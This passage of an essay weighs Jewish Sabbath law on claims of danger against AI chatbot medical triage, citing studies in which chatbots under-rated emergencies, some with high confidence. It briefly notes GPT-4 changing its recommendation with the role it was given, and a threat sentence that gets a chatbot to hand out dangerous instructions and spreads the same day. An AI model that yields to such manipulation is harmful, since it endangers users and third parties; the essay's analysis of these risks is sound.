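By these figures, someone in the same imaginary group of 10,000 who reports suicidal thoughts has about a 0.6% chance of dying, three times the average. Someone who reports none still has a chance of about 0.14%, less than a third below the average. Twelve of the 20 deaths would be among people who had reported no such thoughts.

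The studies followed people for different lengths of time, often years, so the calculation is little help in judging a person's risk on a given night. It is also no reason to dismiss a person who says he is suicidal, because he needs help with his distress even if he would have survived without it.

For suicide and diabetes, the evidence supports giving less weight to a patient's denial of danger than to a claim of it, as Jewish law does. A person may say he is fine because he is ashamed or confused, or because he can't yet feel the illness. Fewer things lead someone to claim a danger that isn't there, though anxiety can, and so can wanting something that only a sick person gets.

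None of the studies supports the stronger idea that a patient judges danger better than his doctors, let alone better than a hundred of them. In the English hospitals, staff who raised an alarm were right far more often than patients who did. The patient's claim is valuable because it adds to what the doctors know, but it adds less once they have good tests. After a normal cardiogram and repeated normal blood tests, the father's feeling that something is wrong with his heart is weak evidence.

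Whether to trust a claim also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A one-in-five chance that the claim is right is ample reason to send a second doctor to the bedside, but not enough to justify opening a man's chest.

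## Whose estimate of danger should an AI system follow?

Patients and families can now describe their symptoms to a chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Some users will say they are in danger when nothing else they write suggests it, and others will deny a danger that seems obvious.

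No posek appears to have published a ruling on whether a chatbot's answer can establish that a life is in danger on the Sabbath. Rabbis have written about AI in medicine, but mostly about who should make the final decision.

### What rabbis have written about medical AI

In June 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism unanimously approved *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins. Nevins (2019) observed that people generally regard medical AI as a tool, not a responsible caregiver. He asked whether such a system might one day resemble a health care proxy, a person who makes treatment decisions for a patient, or whether a human must always settle matters of life and death.

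One of Nevins's Talmudic sources suggests how a machine could help without deciding. A Jew may extend the distance he can walk on the Sabbath by having food placed at a certain spot beforehand. The Talmud lets an elephant or a monkey carry the food there, as long as the sender watches and another person receives it. Nevins infers that if people who are bound by the law begin and complete an act, something non-human might do the part in between. On this model, a family could ask a chatbot about a symptom and then decide for themselves. But the family usually can't check whether the chatbot's answer is right, as the sender can check that the monkey has delivered the food.

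In *AI in Medicine* (Jewish Action, spring 2026), Jason Weiner, an Orthodox rabbi at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, is more worried about the values behind an AI system's answer. He thinks Jewish law might require doctors to use AI if it helps them save lives. But he cites a case in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave opposite recommendations about the same patient depending on whether the prompt told it to act as a doctor or an insurance reviewer. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. If a program predicts that a patient will die, doctors may stop trying to save him and so make the prediction come true.

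Weiner compares this to the dispute over the definition of death. Doctors can test whether a patient meets a definition, but they can't determine from medicine alone which definition is correct. He doesn't discuss the Sabbath, but the same distinction applies there. If a chatbot tells a man his chest pain can wait until Monday, its advice, like that of the doctor at the dinner table, depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable as well as on medical facts. The chatbot's standard for acceptable risk did not come from Jewish law.

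The article's conclusion that the final decision should remain with those closest to the patient comes from a discussion of patients who can no longer say what they want. Weiner mentions an unpublished Florida study in which relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly about 40% of the time and an AI system about 75%. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach thought that doctors consult the family because relatives know best what the patient would have wanted, so on his view a more accurate program's prediction could outweigh theirs. Moshe Feinstein implied that a patient would want whatever his loving relatives suggest, and on that view no program can replace them.

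Feinstein's reason doesn't apply to judging danger. A wife doesn't know whether her husband is having a heart attack just because she loves him, and Sabbath law lets a doctor who is a stranger overrule her. Relatives are still useful because they can see the patient.

In his doctoral thesis at Bar-Ilan University, *האם ניתן להסתמך על נתוני העתק (Big Data) בדיני נפשות כברפואה*, Ben-Zakai (2026) asks whether doctors may rely on computer analysis of huge medical datasets in matters of life and death. He surveyed medical staff and interviewed seven experts. He concludes from the survey that a doctor who disagrees with the system should follow his own judgment, consult a senior colleague, and remain responsible for the result. He had expected something similar in his master's thesis, *What is the place of Decision Supported Technologies in Medical Decisions?* (Ben-Zakai, 2018), which began from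 the saying that a judge has only what his eyes see.

This is sensible advice for choosing a treatment, but it doesn't distinguish a doctor who ignores a false alarm from one who ignores a correct warning. That difference matters on the Sabbath because the law treats a claim of danger more favourably than a denial.

### Expert, layperson or instrument?

The effect of a chatbot's answer on the Sabbath would depend on which existing category it resembles most.

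| If a chatbot counts as | Its warning of danger | Its reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | Justifies breaking the Sabbath, even if one doctor disagrees | Can defeat a doctor's warning if the patient or another expert agrees with it |
| A layperson | Justifies breaking the Sabbath if no doctor rules out the danger | Has no force against a doctor's warning |
| An instrument | Counts for as much as a competent person thinks it shows | Counts for as much as a competent person thinks it shows |

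The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham would probably be open to the first comparison. He argues in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* that if software becomes expert enough, people may rely on it even for decisions in Jewish law, except where the law requires a formal authority such as the ancient high court. His argument seems stronger for medical facts than for legal rulings, since the codes already accept medical opinions from doctors who don't keep Jewish law.

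But counting a chatbot as an expert would let patients override their doctors too easily. Suppose the woman recovering from pneumonia feels strong enough to fast, but her doctor tells her to eat. If a chatbot agrees with her, the two of them outvote the doctor under the Yom Kippur rules. Conversely, if two experts outweigh a hundred, a man who wants to eat could overrule a hundred doctors by opening the same chatbot in two windows. Two copies of one program don't amount to two opinions, just as two doctors repeating the same guideline don't.

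Comparing a chatbot to a layperson avoids these results. The chatbot would not meet Kagan's requirement that the layperson be Jewish, but its warning, like the non-Jewish neighbour's, could still make a family member see the danger.

There are also precedents for instruments. Ben-Zakai's doctoral thesis discusses computer programs that check Torah scrolls and a device that scans the cloths women use to check for menstrual blood. But these tools examine the scroll or cloth directly, as a thermometer measures the patient, while a chatbot usually has only a typed description. That makes it more like a medical handbook that can answer questions. A family that reads in a handbook that a tight chest can mean a heart attack has learned to recognise a possible danger. Reading that most chest pain is harmless tells them very little about the father's.

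So the safest rule would let a chatbot's warning create a doubt, but not let its reassurance remove a doubt that a patient or doctor has raised. The warning should concern the particular patient, because a standard line at the end of every answer telling users to see a doctor if they are worried is not evidence that this patient is in danger.

An observant family will rarely face this question at home on Friday night. If they suspect danger, they should call an ambulance rather than type to an AI system, and otherwise they have no reason to use the phone. The question is more likely to arise when a patient is preparing for Yom Kippur, or when someone in a hospital is already using the system.

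### How well do chatbots recognise emergencies?

The codes count a doctor's opinion only if he knows the illness, so a chatbot's medical accuracy is relevant too. Researchers usually test chatbots by giving them written cases and comparing their urgency ratings with doctors' ratings. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when he should have gone to an emergency department at once.

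That figure comes from only four case descriptions, two of a worsening asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in another 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. In one explanation of the asthma case, the tool identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

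An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because the company designed the tool for people to ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). The researchers had asked for one of four letters and had not allowed questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this mattered by giving the original 60 cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they could answer freely. In all the free-text errors, the models recommended same-day care instead of immediate care. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of answers when they had to choose a letter, and in every answer when they could write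 freely.

The format can therefore raise or lower the result, and 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. This does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. Real conversations may not be safer either. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some left out important details, and others misread the answer.

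In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (July 2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three newer chatbots. Specialists marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The researchers deliberately included far more emergencies than patients normally ask about, so these are not error rates for everyday use.

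Chatbots did better with psychiatric emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 112 cases with the help of an AI model, and a psychiatrist checked them. Each of the 15 chatbots received a long message containing every fact it needed. They rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Nearly all their other mistakes overstated the urgency. When a person needed an appointment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only about one time in five and usually treated the case as more urgent.

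In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but justified waiting on the grounds that he had no active suicidal intent. They reported high confidence in all 23 of those answers. In Jewish law a doctor's "I don't know" can be reason enough to feed a patient, but a system that almost always reports high confidence rarely gives its user that protection.

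Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the banner directing ChatGPT Health users to a suicide crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts in their main follow-up test. In another case, a man said that he had thought of a particular method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests and other findings, even though a normal blood test does not show whether someone will harm himself. The tool still advised him each time to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors considered acceptable.

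### Four conversations

Suppose the father's chest had felt tight an hour before sunset on Friday, and he had told a chatbot that he thought it was his heart. Heartburn seems more likely from his description. The chatbot may say so, but it should still tell him to get emergency help, because it can't run a cardiogram and nothing he types can rule out a heart attack. His own belief that it is his heart is another reason to think he may be in danger.

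The answer should change if he has just come home from hospital with normal tests and the same mild pain. The chatbot could then explain the results and tell him which new symptoms would be a reason to go back. If he asks the same question twenty times that evening, telling him to go to hospital each time would only make him more afraid. But the chatbot should first ask whether anything has changed, because an anxious man can also have a heart attack.

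In the second conversation, a man with asthma writes that he has used his inhaler four times without relief. He adds that he is fine and that his brother says he always makes a fuss. Under Rabbi Yannai's ruling, a doctor's warning outweighs a patient's denial. A chatbot doesn't need a doctor's standing to repeat the advice in any asthma handbook about an inhaler that has stopped working. It should tell him to call an ambulance and explain why.

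The brother's opinion should not count here, because he is a layperson denying a danger and may not even be in the room. ChatGPT Health was somewhat swayed by this kind of remark. In cases where doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, such remarks raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%, though nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

A denial of suicidal thoughts is harder to handle. If a woman writes that everyone would be better off without her and then says she didn't mean anything by it, the chatbot should still ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and tell her how to reach a crisis line. But her words are weaker evidence than a psychiatrist's assessment, since she might be quoting a song or writing a story, and the chatbot can't see her face. They are seldom enough reason to send the police to her home.

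In the third conversation, a woman with anorexia says her doctor has told her to eat on Yom Kippur, but she feels well and wants a second opinion. The chatbot should support the doctor's advice, because it has not examined her and is hearing the case for fasting from someone whose illness makes that case attractive. If she worries that measured portions could cause a relapse, the chatbot can help her write a question about this for her doctor before the fast.

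If the doctor sees no danger but the chatbot does, the chatbot should find out what the doctor knew. Suppose a doctor told a man on Thursday that his leg was only bruised, and on Friday it is swollen and he is short of breath. The doctor gave his opinion before the man became short of breath, so he has not denied the danger of a blood clot in the lungs. The chatbot should send the man to emergency care. If nothing has changed since a careful examination, the doctor's opinion should normally prevail, but the chatbot can still name the possible condition and suggest that the man ask whether the doctor ruled it out. The man may also have misunderstood the doctor, which is another reason to send him back with a precise question.

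In the last conversation, a man writes that he will kill himself unless the chatbot helps him read his former wife's private messages. As with the father who threatened suicide over a family party, the threat may be both manipulative and sincere. The chatbot should treat the danger as real and offer him help. It should refuse to help him spy on her, because reading her messages would not make him safe and could endanger her.

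Other requests are closer to a genuine need. A mother writes that her toddler has swallowed some of the mother's heart tablets and asks how many would be fatal. Someone planning to harm himself could ask the same thing. The chatbot can tell her to call an ambulance or a poison centre at once and have the packet ready, which helps the child more than a number would. Covering a lamp on the Sabbath instead of switching it off follows the same reasoning.

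A chatbot has less reason than the rabbis did to assume good faith. A believer who lied to get food on Yom Kippur risked being cut off by God, but a stranger who invents an emergency online risks almost nothing. David Zvi Hoffmann feared that one successful threat would teach other people to make threats. That risk is greater with chatbots, because if a sentence gets one to give out dangerous instructions, anyone can copy it the same day.

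### Where the comparison breaks down

The rule about a hundred doctors protects life by setting aside a religious prohibition. If the patient is wrong, he has eaten on a fast day and nobody else is worse off. A false alarm from an AI system may harm the user in other ways. A message to a teenager's parents could reveal that he is gay. A report to the police could put a woman in a locked ward and destroy her trust in anyone who offers help.

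Jewish law does not apply the same leniency when acting and not acting could both cause harm, as Radbaz's ruling on harmful medicines and Zilberstein's on disputed surgery show. The Sabbath rules therefore do not support the principle that any sign of danger justifies any response.

The evidence an AI system needs should depend on what it is about to do. A vague remark is enough reason to ask a user whether he is safe, because the question barely inconveniences him. A plausible symptom justifies advising him to go to hospital, even though the visit would take up his evening. Contacting someone else without the user's consent can deprive him of his privacy or liberty, so the system should have strong evidence of immediate danger, and preferably a trained person should review the conversation first.

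The number of users also matters, because a response that seems right for one frightened man may be unworkable as a general policy. As an illustration, suppose that each of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users had one conversation, and that one conversation in a thousand was about a real emergency. A system that missed 5.5% of these, the rate in the psychiatric test, would miss 2,200 emergencies a day. If it also raised a false alarm in 2% of the other conversations, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms a day.

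A doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients, and a colleague may notice them, but a chatbot that misjudges asthma can give the same bad advice everywhere people use it. Asking the chatbot again offers little protection. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the three chatbots gave clinically consistent answers to between 85% and 94% of questions when the researchers asked them again several days later. If the first answer was wrong, the second would often be wrong too, and if the two differed, a patient could not tell which to believe.

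But a developer who finds such a mistake can correct it for everyone at once. Weiner wants clinical trials and regular audits of medical AI, along with people trained to understand both the technology and the patient's religious values. He compares these people to the supervisors many rabbis required in fertility clinics before permitting treatment there. A supervisor couldn't sit in on millions of conversations but could test a system beforehand with cases like the four above, much as a rabbi, according to the Jerusalem Talmud, should teach his community before an emergency.
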